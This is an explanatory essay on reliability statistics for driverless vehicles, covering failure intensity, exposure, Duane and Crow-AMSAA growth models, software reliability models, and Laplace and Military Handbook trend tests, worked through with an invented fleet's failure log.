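# Does a falling failure rate show that a driverless vehicle is becoming more reliable?

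## Failure intensity, exposure and reliability growth

Reliability engineers study how often machines and programs fail, and under what conditions. Their basic record is a log of failures against some measure of use, such as running hours or miles driven. When failures become less frequent as use accumulates, engineers commonly interpret the falling curve as reliability growth, meaning that the thing under test is getting better. Companies that develop driverless vehicles keep similar logs, and outside researchers often interpret them the same way. How far this interpretation holds depends on what the log includes and what the curve measures.

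### How companies test and deploy driverless vehicles

A driverless vehicle is a car or truck whose software does all of the driving, using data from cameras and other sensors. Its developer sets an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the vehicle is supposed to drive. For instance, the domain might be the surface streets of one city, except in heavy snow. Most companies start with a small domain and widen it over the years.

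Road testing usually begins with a safety driver, who watches the vehicle from behind the wheel and takes over when something goes wrong. A switch from automated to manual driving during testing is called a disengagement. According to Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, a disengagement can start either when the vehicle's own monitoring detects a problem and gives up control, or when the monitoring detects nothing and the safety driver steps in anyway. The number of disengagements therefore depends partly on the driver, which is one of several defects in the data. Researchers still use the data heavily because California required testing companies to report disengagements and published the reports.

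In rider-only service, nobody inside the vehicle drives or supervises it. With no safety driver to take over, there are no disengagements of the old kind to record, and crashes become the main events that outsiders can count. In 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator for vehicle safety, ordered companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles, whoever caused them. The crash reports do not include the fleet's total mileage, so anyone who wants to calculate a rate has to find the mileage elsewhere.

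The software keeps changing while the fleet is in use. Developers send it to the vehicles in releases, each a fixed version that stays in use until the next one replaces it. A two-year driving log may cover dozens of releases, so it combines failures from many versions of the software.

### Failures, faults and exposure

A failure is an event in which the system does not do what its makers or users require, under a definition they fixed in advance. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from NIST, the US standards institute, leaves that definition to the engineer and the customer. Its analysis treats a catastrophic failure the same as a measurement that drifts slightly out of specification, so a count of failures alone does not show how severe any of them was.

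A fault is a defect in a design or program that causes failures when certain conditions arise. Suppose a driving program misreads stop signs half hidden by leaves. Every vehicle that runs the release has the fault, but a failure occurs only when one of them meets such a sign. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth Models* (2015), a chapter from a study of US defence testing, points out that a given piece of code can be thought of as responding identically every time the same operation calls on it. The timing of those calls is random. One fault may cause no failures for 50,000 miles and then three in a single week in June, when leaves hide more signs.

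Exposure is the amount of use over which failures are counted. Idaho National Laboratory's *Glossary* defines it as the time during which the events of interest can occur, and requires its units to be stated. Lindqvist (2006), in *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems*, allows time to be measured by anything that never decreases as the calendar advances, such as kilometres. The choice of unit can change the trend. If a fleet continues to have one failure per hundred hours but moves into slower traffic, and its average speed drops from 30 to 15 miles an hour, it goes from one failure per 3,000 miles to one per 1,500.

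Differences in exposure can reverse a comparison between companies. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) reanalyses the California disengagement reports of four companies for December 2017 to November 2019. Waymo had the most disengagements, 224, while Zoox had 58. But Waymo had driven far more, so its rate per thousand miles was the lowest of the four, at 0.083, and Zoox's was the highest, at 0.593.

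### The count, its expected value and the intensity

Here t is the exposure so far, and N(t) is the number of failures up to t. N(t) rises by one at each failure and never falls. It is partly random, because the same fleet driving the same miles again would meet different traffic. The expected count, Λ(t), is the average of N(t) over all the histories the fleet might have had.

Failure intensity is the slope of the expected count:

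λ(t) = dΛ(t)/dt

Over a further Δt miles, where Δt is small, the expected number of failures is about λ(t)Δt. Analysts can't observe λ(t) directly, but they can split the exposure into blocks and estimate the average intensity in each block by dividing its failures by its miles.

A hypothetical fleet drives 400,000 miles and records 40 events in the first 100,000 miles, 28 in the second, 20 in the third and 12 in the fourth.

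| Miles driven | Events in block | Events per 1,000 miles in block | Events so far, N(t) | Events per 1,000 miles so far, N(t)/t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100,000 | 40 | 0.40 | 40 | 0.40 |
| 100,000–200,000 | 28 | 0.28 | 68 | 0.34 |
| 200,000–300,000 | 20 | 0.20 | 88 | 0.29 |
| 300,000–400,000 | 12 | 0.12 | 100 | 0.25 |

The rate per block falls 70 percent, from 0.40 to 0.12 events per thousand miles. People mean this kind of curve when they speak of a falling failure rate.

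Reliability is a different quantity from intensity: it is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated amount of use under stated conditions. Getting from one to the other takes a model. The usual choice is the non-homogeneous Poisson process, in which events occur independently at a rate that may change with exposure. Under this model the number of failures between t and t + x follows a Poisson distribution with mean Λ(t + x) − Λ(t). A Poisson count with mean m comes out as zero with probability exp(−m). So the probability of driving a further x miles without a failure is

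R(x | t) = exp(−[Λ(t + x) − Λ(t)])

The formula contains Λ(t + x), the expected count at a mileage the fleet has not reached yet, so calculating it requires an assumption about the future. The simplest assumption is that the company freezes the software and keeps driving in the same conditions, so the intensity stays constant. The bracket then reduces to λx. At 0.12 events per thousand miles, the invented fleet has about an 89 percent chance of covering its next 1,000 miles without an event and about a 30 percent chance of covering 10,000. At the first block's rate of 0.40, those chances would have been 67 percent and a little under 2 percent.

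### Two quantities that people confuse with intensity

The last column of the table is the cumulative average, N(t)/t. It ends at 0.25 events per 1,000 miles, about twice the rate in the final block, because it still includes the 40 events from the first 100,000 miles. According to the National Research Council's *Reliability Metrics* (2015), the customary estimate of mean time between failures is the reciprocal of this average, total time on test divided by total failures, which for this fleet gives 4,000 miles. That is a sensible summary when the intensity is constant, but when the intensity has been falling, it underestimates the current distance between failures. The final block alone gives about 8,300 miles.

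In this example, the cumulative average makes the fleet look worse than it now is, but it can also hide a deterioration, because it falls whenever the current intensity is below the average to date, even if the intensity has started to rise. Suppose the invented fleet drives a fifth block with 20 events. Its rate per block rises from 0.12 to 0.20, yet the cumulative average falls from 0.25 to 0.24. A chart of events per mile since the start of the programme would therefore show continued improvement despite the setback.

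Failure intensity can also be confused with the hazard rate, which applies to things that fail only once and is the rate at which units that have lasted so far fail. If a few sensors in a batch have bad solder joints, those sensors fail within weeks and the sound ones remain. The hazard rate then falls, although no sensor has improved. A vehicle that fails at a junction normally goes back on the road and can fail again, so its history is a sequence of failures, and the intensity is the rate at which they occur.

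Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. NIST holds that it is incorrect to speak of failure rates for systems that are repaired and returned to use, while Idaho National Laboratory uses "failure rate" for both repairable and unrepairable systems and reserves "hazard rate" for unrepairable ones. Intensity and hazard are also easy to confuse because, as Lindqvist explains, the intensity function of a non-homogeneous Poisson process is identical to the hazard function for the time to the first failure, so the same formula can describe either. He notes that Ascher and Feingold complained in a 1984 book that researchers and practitioners kept missing the difference, and that they gave simple examples of how wrong the resulting conclusions could be. When people quote a "failure rate" for a driverless fleet, they nearly always mean events per mile, which is an estimate of intensity.

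### Reliability growth is a change in the system

Some of the statistical literature uses terms that equate a falling rate of failures with improvement. *An Integral Measure of Aging/Rejuvenation for Repairable and Non-repairable Systems* (2007) calls a system "improving", or even "happy", whenever its rate of failures decreases. This is harmless as a name for the shape of a function. Pan and colleagues use a stronger term in their analysis of the California data, where they equate a monthly decline in disengagements per mile with reliability growth on the mileage scale, although they add that changes in routes and fleet make-up may account for some of the variation.

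Engineers who run development programmes tend to use "growth" more narrowly. In a guidance chapter, SaRS, the British Safety and Reliability Society, reserves the word for deliberate improvement through methodical changes to design, manufacture or operating procedures, while noting that people sometimes use it loosely for any improvement. ReliaSoft's *Reliability Growth and Repairable System Analysis Reference*, a software vendor's manual, does not count rework or temporary fixes as growth. It also warns that removing weak units from a mixed population can make reliability appear to grow when the design has not changed.

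Reliability growth, in the narrower sense useful here, is an increase in reliability that comes from changes to the system itself, normally the repair of faults. After a disengagement, the safety driver deals with the situation and switches the automation back on, with the same fault still in the program. Reliability engineers call this a minimal repair, one that leaves the system as it was just before the failure. Growth requires somebody to trace the failure to its cause and change the system, usually in a later release. The National Research Council describes the standard defence version of that work as a cycle of testing, analysing and fixing, followed by a retest to check that the old failure mode has gone and that no new one has appeared. Statisticians have built growth models on this cycle.

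On this definition, a falling curve and reliability growth can each occur without the other. The National Research Council gives the example of a system that is tested in the cold, improved, and then tested in the heat. Its measured reliability may drop even though it now has fewer ways to fail. For driverless vehicles, the worry is the opposite case, in which the curve falls without growth. The invented fleet's events could have fallen from 40 to 28, 20 and 12 because engineers repaired faults. The company could also have sent more of its cars to quiet suburbs or stopped logging some kinds of event, and chance may have lowered the count in any block. The falling curve is evidence for growth, but its strength depends on how well the other explanations can be ruled out.

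### Four conclusions from one curve

People who look at a falling curve tend to conclude that the system improved, that its present rate of failure is low, that it will go on improving, or that it is safe. They easily move from one of these conclusions to another.

The claim that the system improved means that the software at 400,000 miles is more reliable than the software at the start, and that changes in the vehicle caused the difference in the log. A vehicle can improve in this sense and still be very unreliable.

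The trend in a failure rate shows little about whether the present rate is low. The invented fleet now has an event about every 8,300 miles, and whether that is low depends on what the events are and what they are compared with. A rival fleet that had held steady at one event per 100,000 miles would show no improvement but have a much better record. The estimate also depends on the conditions in which the fleet drove. The National Research Council denies that any system has a single true mean time between failures, because reliability varies with the stresses and the pattern of use.

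Any expectation of further improvement is a forecast. Each block in the example after the first has 60 to 71 percent as many events as the one before, and continuing the series at 70 percent gives about eight events in the next 100,000 miles. That forecast will hold only if the company keeps finding and repairing faults at a similar pace without adding new ones, which the first four counts don't guarantee. Zhao and colleagues consider such forecasts useful for planning road tests but a bad basis for deciding whether a vehicle is safe enough.

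The vehicle is safe if it injures and kills people rarely enough by some standard, often a human benchmark, which is an estimate of the crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads. The curve would look the same whether the twelve events in the last block were all needless stops or eleven needless stops and a pedestrian's death. Even a block with no events would be weak evidence of safety if serious crashes happen only once in several million miles.

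## Why repairing faults should make the failure rate fall

The habit of reading a falling failure rate as a sign of growing reliability comes from development testing. Engineers repair the faults they find in these tests, so they have good reason to expect fewer failures later. Since the 1960s they have had formulas for how the failure rate should fall.

### Test, analyse and fix

In hardware development, engineers test equipment, analyse its failures and fix their causes one at a time. Suppose an aircraft generator seizes on the bench because oil doesn't reach a bearing at high speed. Redesigning the oil feed should stop these seizures and reduce the generator's failure intensity by the amount they contributed. According to *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, a NASA paper, easily corrected failures often come from design oversights, such as a badly chosen material or wrong assumptions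 about the equipment's operating environment.

The National Research Council pictures real reliability growth as a staircase, with a step at each design change. The early steps tend to be the largest, because a failure mode (a particular way of failing) that occurs often is likely to turn up early, and repairing it prevents many failures. Programmes also leave some known failure modes unrepaired, because a redesign would cost too much or isn't feasible. The failure intensity can't fall below what those modes contribute, however long the test lasts.

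### Duane's straight line

J. T. Duane of General Electric noticed that the staircases of quite different machines followed a common pattern. Duane (1964), in *Learning Curve Approach to Reliability Monitoring*, reported remarkably similar rates of improvement in several mechanical and electromechanical systems under development. The *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems*, a British handbook on reliability and maintainability, puts the number at five types of system, including hydro-mechanical devices, aircraft generators and a jet engine. When Duane divided the failures so far by the operating hours so far, and plotted the result against hours with both axes on a logarithmic scale, the points lay close to a straight line. The line corresponds to the formula

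N(t)/t = K·t^(−α)

K sets the level and α sets the steepness. Taking logarithms gives log(N(t)/t) = log K − α·log t, which is a straight line in log t with slope −α.

The left-hand side is the cumulative average, which lags behind the current intensity when failures are becoming rarer. To get the intensity, multiply both sides by t, so that N(t) = K·t^(1−α). Treating this smooth curve as the expected count and taking its slope gives

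λ(t) = (1 − α)·K·t^(−α)

So under Duane's pattern the current intensity is always the cumulative average multiplied by (1 − α).

The invented fleet's cumulative average was 0.40 events per thousand miles after 100,000 miles and 0.25 after 400,000. Two points are enough to fix the line:

α = ln(0.40/0.25) / ln(400,000/100,000) = 0.470/1.386 ≈ 0.34

The current intensity is then 0.66 × 0.25, or about 0.165 events per thousand miles, which is about one event every 6,000 miles. This is higher than the 0.12 the fleet recorded in its last block. Duane's curve drops steeply at first and then flattens, and a Duane curve through these two points gives about 17 events in the last block, where the fleet had 12.

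Engineers came to treat α as a grade for repair work. NIST's *Duane plots* puts the slope, α, between 0.3 and 0.6 for nearly all improvement tests. A slope of 0.3 suggests a minimally effective test, perhaps with an inexperienced team or poorly understood failure mechanisms, and 0.6 is close to the best that industry achieves. The invented fleet's 0.34 would put its engineers near the bottom of that range, if repairs caused the fall in its failure rate.

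Planners also use α to estimate how much test time they need, and a small change in α changes the estimate a lot. According to the *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems*, raising the mean time between failures from 60 to 600 hours takes about 9,000 hours of testing if α is 0.40, and about 7,600 if it is 0.41. A few dozen failures are too few to measure the slope that precisely.

Duane's line is a pattern in data, and ReliaSoft points out that no underlying theory lets an engineer calculate its parameters in advance. Taken literally, the formula gives an infinite failure rate at the start of the test and endless improvement afterwards. According to the British manual, neither problem makes the formula unusable in practice. The manual treats the logarithmic scale as a greater concern, because it compresses the later part of a programme and makes the plot insensitive to changes there. It recommends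 using a moving average or a similar check alongside the plot.

### Crow's process and the estimate of β

In the 1970s Larry Crow, at the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity, turned Duane's line into a statistical model. He treated the failures as a non-homogeneous Poisson process with expected count Λ(t) = λt^β and intensity

λ(t) = λβt^(β−1)

Here λ without brackets is a constant, and λ(t) is the intensity. Setting λ = K and β = 1 − α gives Duane's formulas. In this model, unlike Duane's, the actual count scatters around the curve, so an analyst can estimate how uncertain the slope is and test whether the curve fits. Engineers call this the power-law, Crow or Crow-AMSAA model. In the formulas here β is always the exponent, but NIST's *NHPP power law* uses β for Duane's slope and b for the exponent.

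For a test that runs for a fixed exposure T, with N failures at exposures X₁, X₂, … up to X_N, the maximum-likelihood estimate (the value of β that makes the observed failure times most probable) is

β̂ = N / [ln(T/X₁) + ln(T/X₂) + … + ln(T/X_N)]

If the failures are spread evenly over the test, the logarithms average about 1, so the estimate is near 1. An early failure has a large T/X and therefore a large logarithm, so when failures cluster near the start, the sum in the denominator grows and the estimate drops below 1.

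NIST's *Power law (Duane) model* gives the example of a 1,500-hour test with ten failures, at 5, 40, 43, 175, 389, 712, 747, 795, 1,299 and 1,478 hours. The natural logarithms of 1,500 divided by each failure time add up to 18.6. NIST uses N − 1 instead of N in the numerator to correct a bias in small samples, so β̂ is 9/18.6, or 0.48. The estimated mean time between failures at the end of the test is T/(N·β̂), about 310 hours, roughly twice the 150 hours from dividing total time by total failures. But with only ten failures the 80 percent confidence interval is wide, from 158 to 549 hours, and it is valid only if the power law is the right curve.

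The failure intensity is constant when β equals 1, rises when β is above 1, and falls when β is below 1. ReliaSoft's *Crow-AMSAA (NHPP)* describes a falling intensity as indicative of reliability growth. That is a fair interpretation in a test-and-fix programme, where everyone involved knows that engineers are changing the design.

The formula, however, contains nothing about repair. The National Research Council notes that the same power law can represent systems that are "bad as old" after each repair (minimal repair). A β of 0.66 describes when the failures happened. Interpreting it as reliability growth also depends on what the analyst knows or supposes about the engineers' work during that time.

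ReliaSoft also advises using the model to track reliability only within one test phase. A driverless fleet's two-year log, which covers many releases and new districts, looks more like several phases than one.

### How one fault adds to the failure rate

Software doesn't wear out as mechanical parts do, so the case for reliability growth usually starts from the premise that each fault contributes its own share to the program's failure intensity. Fault i causes failures at a rate φᵢ, which depends on how often the fleet meets the conditions that trigger it. If the faults act independently, the program's failure intensity is the sum of the φᵢ of the remaining faults, and repairing fault i lowers the intensity by φᵢ.

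Suppose the invented fleet starts at 0.40 events per thousand miles, and 0.10 of that comes from the fault that makes vehicles misread stop signs half hidden by leaves. Repairing it correctly lowers the rate to 0.30. Another fault might account for only 0.0001, or one event in ten million miles. Repairing that fault may take just as much work, but the change would be too small to see in the curve.

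Testing also finds the large faults sooner. A fault with rate φᵢ has a probability of exp(−φᵢt) of staying hidden through t miles of driving. If the engineers repair every fault the first time it causes a failure, the expected intensity after t miles is

λ(t) = φ₁·exp(−φ₁t) + φ₂·exp(−φ₂t) + …

Every term shrinks as t grows, and the terms with large φ shrink fastest, so the intensity must fall, steeply at first and then more slowly.

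In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) describe essentially this idea as the basis of software reliability growth models, which fit the failure history of repaired software and extrapolate it. They similarly expect disengagements to become rarer because developers update the vehicles as they learn from testing.

The sum behaves this way only if engineers repair faults promptly and the repairs work without introducing new ones. If a fault appears every 5,000 miles and the fleet drives 20,000 miles before the corrected release arrives, the log will contain about four more events from a fault the engineers already understand.

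The rates φᵢ must also stay constant, and they depend partly on the roads. The stop-sign fault has a large φ in a leafy suburb and a φ near zero on a motorway. Engineers use the term operational profile for the set of situations a system encounters and how often it encounters each one. When the profile changes, every φᵢ can change even if the program stays the same.

Much of the software that controls a driverless vehicle consists of neural networks that developers train on examples, and a failure in one may not come from a faulty line of code that an engineer can correct. The developer instead adds examples and retrains the network, which can change the vehicle's behaviour in many situations at once. Such a repair is therefore only roughly like removing one term from a sum. Zhao and colleagues think too little is known about how these systems learn for anyone to choose the right growth model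 for a given vehicle in advance.

### Adams's measurements at IBM

How fast the curve flattens depends on how much failure rates differ from fault to fault. The best-known measurements come from a 1984 study by Edward Adams of IBM. To decide whether customers should install corrections before the faults had caused them any trouble, a practice called preventive service, Adams needed to know how often each fault would cause a problem if nobody removed it. In *What do we know about software reliability?*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Jones (2020) calls the study one of the few with usage data, which IBM had because it charged customers by machine usage.

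Adams fitted a distribution of fault rates to the records of nine large products, and the table gives the average over the nine. The last column shows the relative number of failures those faults cause, calculated by dividing each share of faults by its mean time to failure.

| Mean time for one fault to cause a failure, in years of use | Share of all faults | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
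| 1.6 | 0.4% | 30.0% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 16 | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 50 | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 158 | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 500 | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 1,580 | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 5,000 | 33.4% | 0.8% |

The most troublesome 1.4 percent of the faults cause more than half of the failures. A third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once every 5,000 years on one machine. Customers still encounter these rare faults because many machines run the same product. Across 10,000 machines, a 5,000-year fault causes about two failures a year.

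With these proportions, early repairs reduce the failure rate much more than later ones. Suppose a program has 1,000 faults distributed as in the table, and engineers repair each one perfectly the first time it appears. The program starts at about 8.4 failures per year of use. After ten years of accumulated use, the engineers have repaired about 46 faults and the rate has fallen to 3.2. Over the next ninety years of use they repair about 145 more, and the rate falls to 1.0. The first 46 repairs remove 62 percent of the original failure rate, and the next 145 remove about 26 percent. Between ten and a hundred years of accumulated use, t, the rate falls roughly as t^(−0.5), which is within the range of slopes that NIST reports for hardware. A wide spread of fault sizes, with steady repair, can therefore produce something close to Duane's line.

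Adams concluded that most of the benefit of preventive service comes from removing a small number of high-rate faults, which customers encounter early in a product's life. Once a product had accumulated hundreds of months of use, he thought the typical customer would do better to correct most problems only after they occurred. Part of his reason was that corrections contain design errors too. Late in a product's life, a correction may remove a fault so rare that the risk of introducing another outweighs the benefit.

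The number of faults repaired is therefore a poor measure of reliability growth. *What you can and cannot do with the basic metrics* connects Adams's result with a study of two releases of a major system. In that study, almost all the faults that testers found before release were in modules that then showed almost no faults in operation. A driverless-vehicle company that announces 500 corrections in a release may have changed its vehicles' failure rate a lot or hardly at all.

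### Four software models

The models that analysts fit to software failures differ mainly in what they assume about the φᵢ and about repair. Four come up often, each named after its two inventors.

Zygmunt Jelinski and Paul Moranda published theirs in 1972. A program starts with N₀ faults, all with the same rate φ. Each failure leads to an immediate, perfect repair, so between failure i − 1 and failure i the rate is

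λᵢ = (N₀ − i + 1)·φ

The time to the next failure has an exponential distribution with the current failure rate. Each repair lowers that rate by the same amount, and it reaches zero once all N₀ faults have been repaired.

Littlewood and Sofer, in *A Bayesian Modification to the Jelinski-Moranda Software Reliability Growth Model*, found it hard to believe that each repair lowers the failure rate by the same amount. Even after a successful repair, nobody knows whether the fault was large or small. They also reported that the model gave over-optimistic predictions on almost every data set they had analysed. For one system in a collection made by John Musa of Bell Labs, the estimate of N₀, the initial number of faults, equalled the number already repaired from the 25th failure onwards. This implied that no faults remained, although the program kept failing.

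Littlewood and Sofer attribute much of the problem to maximum-likelihood estimation. A Bayesian version of the model, which starts from a prior distribution for the unknown quantities, predicted better on the data sets they compared. The equal steps probably contribute as well. Early failures come mostly from large faults, and the model assigns the same large φ to every remaining fault. Only a few faults are then enough to account for the current rate, so the model predicts that the faults will run out sooner than they do.

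Amrit Goel and Kazu Okumoto (1979) kept the equal faults but used a smooth curve:

Λ(t) = a·[1 − exp(−bt)] and λ(t) = ab·exp(−bt)

The constant a is the expected number of failures if testing continues forever, and b is the rate at which each fault is detected. The intensity equals b times the expected number of undetected faults, so the reasoning is close to Jelinski and Moranda's. *Software Reliability Engineering*, a set of lecture notes, lists the assumptions that the count follows a Poisson distribution and that faults are independent and equally likely to be detected. The model also assumes that repair is immediate and introduces no new faults.

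Under the model of Musa and Okumoto (1984), in *A Logarithmic Poisson Execution Time Model for Software Reliability Measurement*, each expected failure lowers the intensity by a constant proportion:

λ(t) = λ₀·exp[−θΛ(t)]

Solving for the expected number of failures gives Λ(t) = (1/θ)·ln(1 + λ₀θt), and the intensity is λ₀/(1 + λ₀θt). If θ is 0.02, each expected failure reduces the remaining intensity by about 2 percent. After fifty expected failures, the intensity is 37 percent of its starting value, and a further repair reduces it by only 37 percent as much as the first did. This is a simple way to represent larger faults being repaired first. Because the logarithm has no upper limit, the expected number of failures keeps growing without limit.

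Bev Littlewood and John Verrall, in 1973, made the effect of a repair uncertain. The time to the i-th failure is exponential with rate λᵢ, and λᵢ is itself random, drawn from a gamma distribution (a flexible family of distributions for positive quantities) with mean k/ψ(i). The analyst chooses ψ, often as a straight line in i. Averaging over the unknown rate, the chance of going more than t miles before the i-th failure is

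P(Tᵢ > t) = [ψ(i)/(ψ(i) + t)]^k

If ψ(i) increases, the rate tends to fall from one repair to the next, but any single repair may raise it. If ψ(i) decreases, the program is getting worse. The model can therefore represent deterioration, which Jelinski and Moranda's can't.

| Model | Unequal faults | Imperfect repair | Unlimited number of faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jelinski-Moranda | No | No | No, exactly N₀ |
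| Goel-Okumoto | No | No | No, a on average |
| Musa-Okumoto | In effect, since early repairs remove more | Not explicitly, and the curve never rises | Yes, no limit on failures |
| Littlewood-Verrall | Yes, at random | Yes | Yes, it sets no total |

The choice of model matters even for the present rate. The next table shows Crow's power law and two of the software models, each drawn through the invented fleet's 40 events at 100,000 miles and 100 events at 400,000. (The other two models need the distance between individual failures, which totals per block don't give.)

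| Model | Events in block 2 | Events in block 3 | Events in block 4 | Events per 1,000 miles at 400,000 miles | Events still to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 23.2 | 19.4 | 17.3 | 0.165 | Unlimited |
| Musa-Okumoto | 25.8 | 19.1 | 15.1 | 0.137 | Unlimited |
| Goel-Okumoto | 27.7 | 19.1 | 13.2 | 0.109 | About 30 |
| Actual counts | 28 | 20 | 12 | | |

Goel and Okumoto's curve fits the counts best and is also the most optimistic. Its present intensity is a third lower than the power law's, and it predicts only about 30 more events, however long the program runs. The good fit is weak evidence for that number, because chance could easily produce 12 events in a block where the power law predicts 17. The limit on future events comes from the assumption that all faults are equal, which Adams's figures contradict. When Zhao and colleagues applied eight models to 528 Waymo disengagements,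 the models also disagreed, and Goel and Okumoto's was on the optimistic side.

### The defence review of growth models

US defence programmes use reliability growth models more formally than software companies do. In 2011 the Army began requiring growth-planning curves for its major acquisitions. A National Research Council panel reviewed the practice in 2015 and spent much of its effort on the assumptions behind the curves.

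The most important assumption is that only the design improvements change between one test and the next. The panel observed that this rules out mixing data from substantially different tests. Laboratory testing, for example, can give a considerably longer mean time between failures than a later field test. Measured reliability can also drop when developers add new functions between tests. The same could happen when a driverless fleet takes on airport pick-ups or night driving.

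The panel also objected that the power law is smooth. Its failure intensity falls continuously, even during weeks of testing when nobody changes the design, whereas real improvement comes from design changes. Applied to a fleet, the model would show the failure rate falling between releases, while every car is still running the same software.

A newer family of defence models avoids this by following individual failure modes. The failure rate drops only when engineers correct a mode, and each correction removes a set fraction of that mode's rate, called the fix effectiveness factor. If a mode causes 0.10 failures per thousand miles and the factor is 0.8, the correction leaves 0.02. These models allow for imperfect repair, but the factor comes from expert judgement or past programmes, so a projection is only as good as that estimate. The panel added that projections are too favourable if the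 analyst leaves out failure modes that testing hasn't yet revealed.

Planners expect reliability to drop when a system moves from development to operational testing, where new failure modes may appear. In a typical planning curve that the panel reproduces, the goal for the last development test is a mean time between failures of 90 hours, but the planners assume 81 hours in the first operational test. The requirement is 65 hours.

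More generally, the panel doubted that time on test is a good predictor of reliability. Reliability depends on many failure modes and many features of the environment, but a growth curve plots only a single number against test hours.

It found growth models reasonable for deciding how much testing to budget, before much is known about the system, as long as the assumed slope is achievable. It also accepted them for tracking the reliability reached so far if somebody checks the assumptions, but said that in many cases they probably only fit a curve and do no better than ordinary regression. It didn't support using them to forecast without a comprehensive validation, and said such a validation would probably show regularly that they can't predict reliability beyond the very near future.

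The panel judged forecasting severely, but it did not dispute that repairing failure modes makes systems more reliable. It objected to drawing conclusions about a system from a curve, and its objections apply more strongly to public roads than to a proving ground, where the tester controls the conditions.

### The inference in numbered premises

The argument that a falling failure rate shows a driverless fleet is becoming more reliable requires four premises. A forecast and a claim about safety each require one additional premise.

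1. The fall in events per mile is larger than chance would produce.
2. The company counts the same kinds of event throughout, over matching exposure.
3. The driving conditions are no easier at the end of the record than at the beginning.
4. Changes to the software have removed more failure rate than they have added.
5. For a forecast: repair will continue in the way the chosen model assumes.
6. For a claim about safety: severe events fall along with the events in the count.

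Premise 4 is almost the same as the conclusion. Outsiders can rarely check it directly, because they don't see which faults the engineers traced or what each correction did, so they infer it from the falling failure rate. Premises 1 to 3 justify that inference by ruling out the other ways the rate could have dropped. People inside the company can check directly whether the old failure modes are gone from the new release.

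In the invented fleet, the rate fell from 0.40 to 0.12 events per thousand miles. If the first three premises hold, the software changes lowered it by a net 0.28. Repairs may have removed 0.35, while new faults, including regressions (things that worked before an update and fail after it), added 0.07. The net result is still reliability growth, but the 0.07 matters for premise 5. As the large faults disappear, each repair removes less, and there is no particular reason for the rate at which updates add new faults to shrink too. At some point the two may balance and the curve will level off, even though the engineers are working as hard as before.

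Premise 6 is separate because repairing a fault removes only the failures caused by that fault. A software release that prevents most unnecessary stops can still leave a rarer and more dangerous fault in the program.

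## Telling a real fall from chance and from pooling

Premise 1 of the argument is that events per mile fell by more than chance would produce. A fleet with a constant failure intensity still has good and bad months, and in a short record the bad months may happen to come first. Statisticians check for this with trend tests, which give the probability that a process in which nothing changes (the null hypothesis) would produce a record at least as lopsided as the observed one.

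### The Laplace and Military Handbook tests

The null hypothesis of the Laplace test is a homogeneous Poisson process, in which failures occur independently at a constant rate. The alternative is a Poisson process whose intensity steadily falls or steadily rises. As Kvaløy and Lindqvist (1998) explain in *TTT-based tests for trend in repairable systems data*, the idea is to compare the average failure time with the midpoint of the record. At a constant rate the two should be close, and an average well before the midpoint suggests that the intensity is falling. For N failures with average position X̄ in a record of fixed length T, the statistic is

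L = (X̄ − T/2) / (T/√(12N))

L approximately follows the standard normal distribution under the null hypothesis, and Kvaløy and Lindqvist consider the approximation good with as few as three failures.

The invented fleet's log gives only totals per block, so the test needs a small adjustment. Place every event at the midpoint of its block, at 50, 150, 250 or 350 thousand miles. With 40, 28, 20 and 12 events, the average position is 154 thousand miles, where a constant rate would lead one to expect 200. Under the null hypothesis an event is equally likely to land in any of the four blocks, so the position of a single event has a standard deviation of 111.8 thousand miles, and the average of 100 events has one of 11.18. The grouped statistic is

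z = (154 − 200)/11.18 ≈ −4.1

A constant-rate Poisson process would give a value this low about once in 50,000 records.

The Military Handbook test has the same null hypothesis, a homogeneous Poisson process, but uses the logarithms that appear in Crow's estimate of β:

M = 2·[ln(T/X₁) + ln(T/X₂) + … + ln(T/X_N)]

If the failure rate is constant, M follows a chi-square distribution with 2N degrees of freedom, so its mean is 2N. A falling rate pushes M above 2N. M also equals 2N/β̂, where β̂ is the maximum-likelihood estimate of β, so an M well above 2N is the same finding as a β̂ well below 1.

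The Laplace test works better when the logarithm of the failure intensity changes linearly with time, and the Military Handbook test works better when the intensity follows a power law. On a short record they can disagree. In NIST's example of ten failures in 1,500 hours, the average failure time is 568 hours, against a midpoint of 750, so the Laplace statistic L is −1.3. A constant-rate process would give a value that low about 9 percent of the time. The Military Handbook statistic M is 37.2, against an expected 20, and a constant-rate process would give a value that high only about 1 percent of the time. But almost a third of M comes from a single failure at 5 hours. Had that failure happened at 50 hours, the probability would have been nearly 4 percent. An analyst who runs both tests and reports only the stronger result therefore overstates the evidence.

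Neither test identifies the cause of a trend. *Trend Analysis*, a handbook chapter on software reliability, lists both fault removal and less effective testing among the reasons a trend changes. Kvaløy and Lindqvist repeat Ascher and Feingold's warning that a significant trend may be part of a slow oscillation. If leaves hide stop signs in summer, a record from June to January could show a convincing fall that reverses by the following June.

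### When events come in clusters

The figure of once in 50,000 holds only if the events are independent, and events in a driving log often aren't. Suppose a car keeps stopping for a badly placed traffic cone, and its safety driver takes over three times before somebody moves the cone. The log then has three events with one cause. If every incident in the invented fleet's log had produced three entries this way, the 100 events would represent only about 33 independent incidents.

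Statisticians call this overdispersion, which means more variation in event counts than a Poisson process would produce. In a Poisson process the variance of a count equals its mean. With three entries per incident, the variance is three times the mean, so the overdispersion factor is 3. Standard errors grow by the square root of the factor, and the test statistic shrinks by the same amount:

z = −4.1/√3 ≈ −2.4

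A process with no trend would now give a value this low about once in 110 records. The fall is still hard to attribute to chance, and the factor would have to exceed 6 for the fall to stop being significant in a one-sided test at the 5 percent level. But most of the apparent certainty came from assuming independence.

An analyst estimates the factor by fitting a curve to the counts and comparing their scatter around it with the scatter expected of Poisson counts. Four blocks are too few for that, so finding out whether the invented fleet's factor is 1 or 3 requires its monthly or weekly counts.

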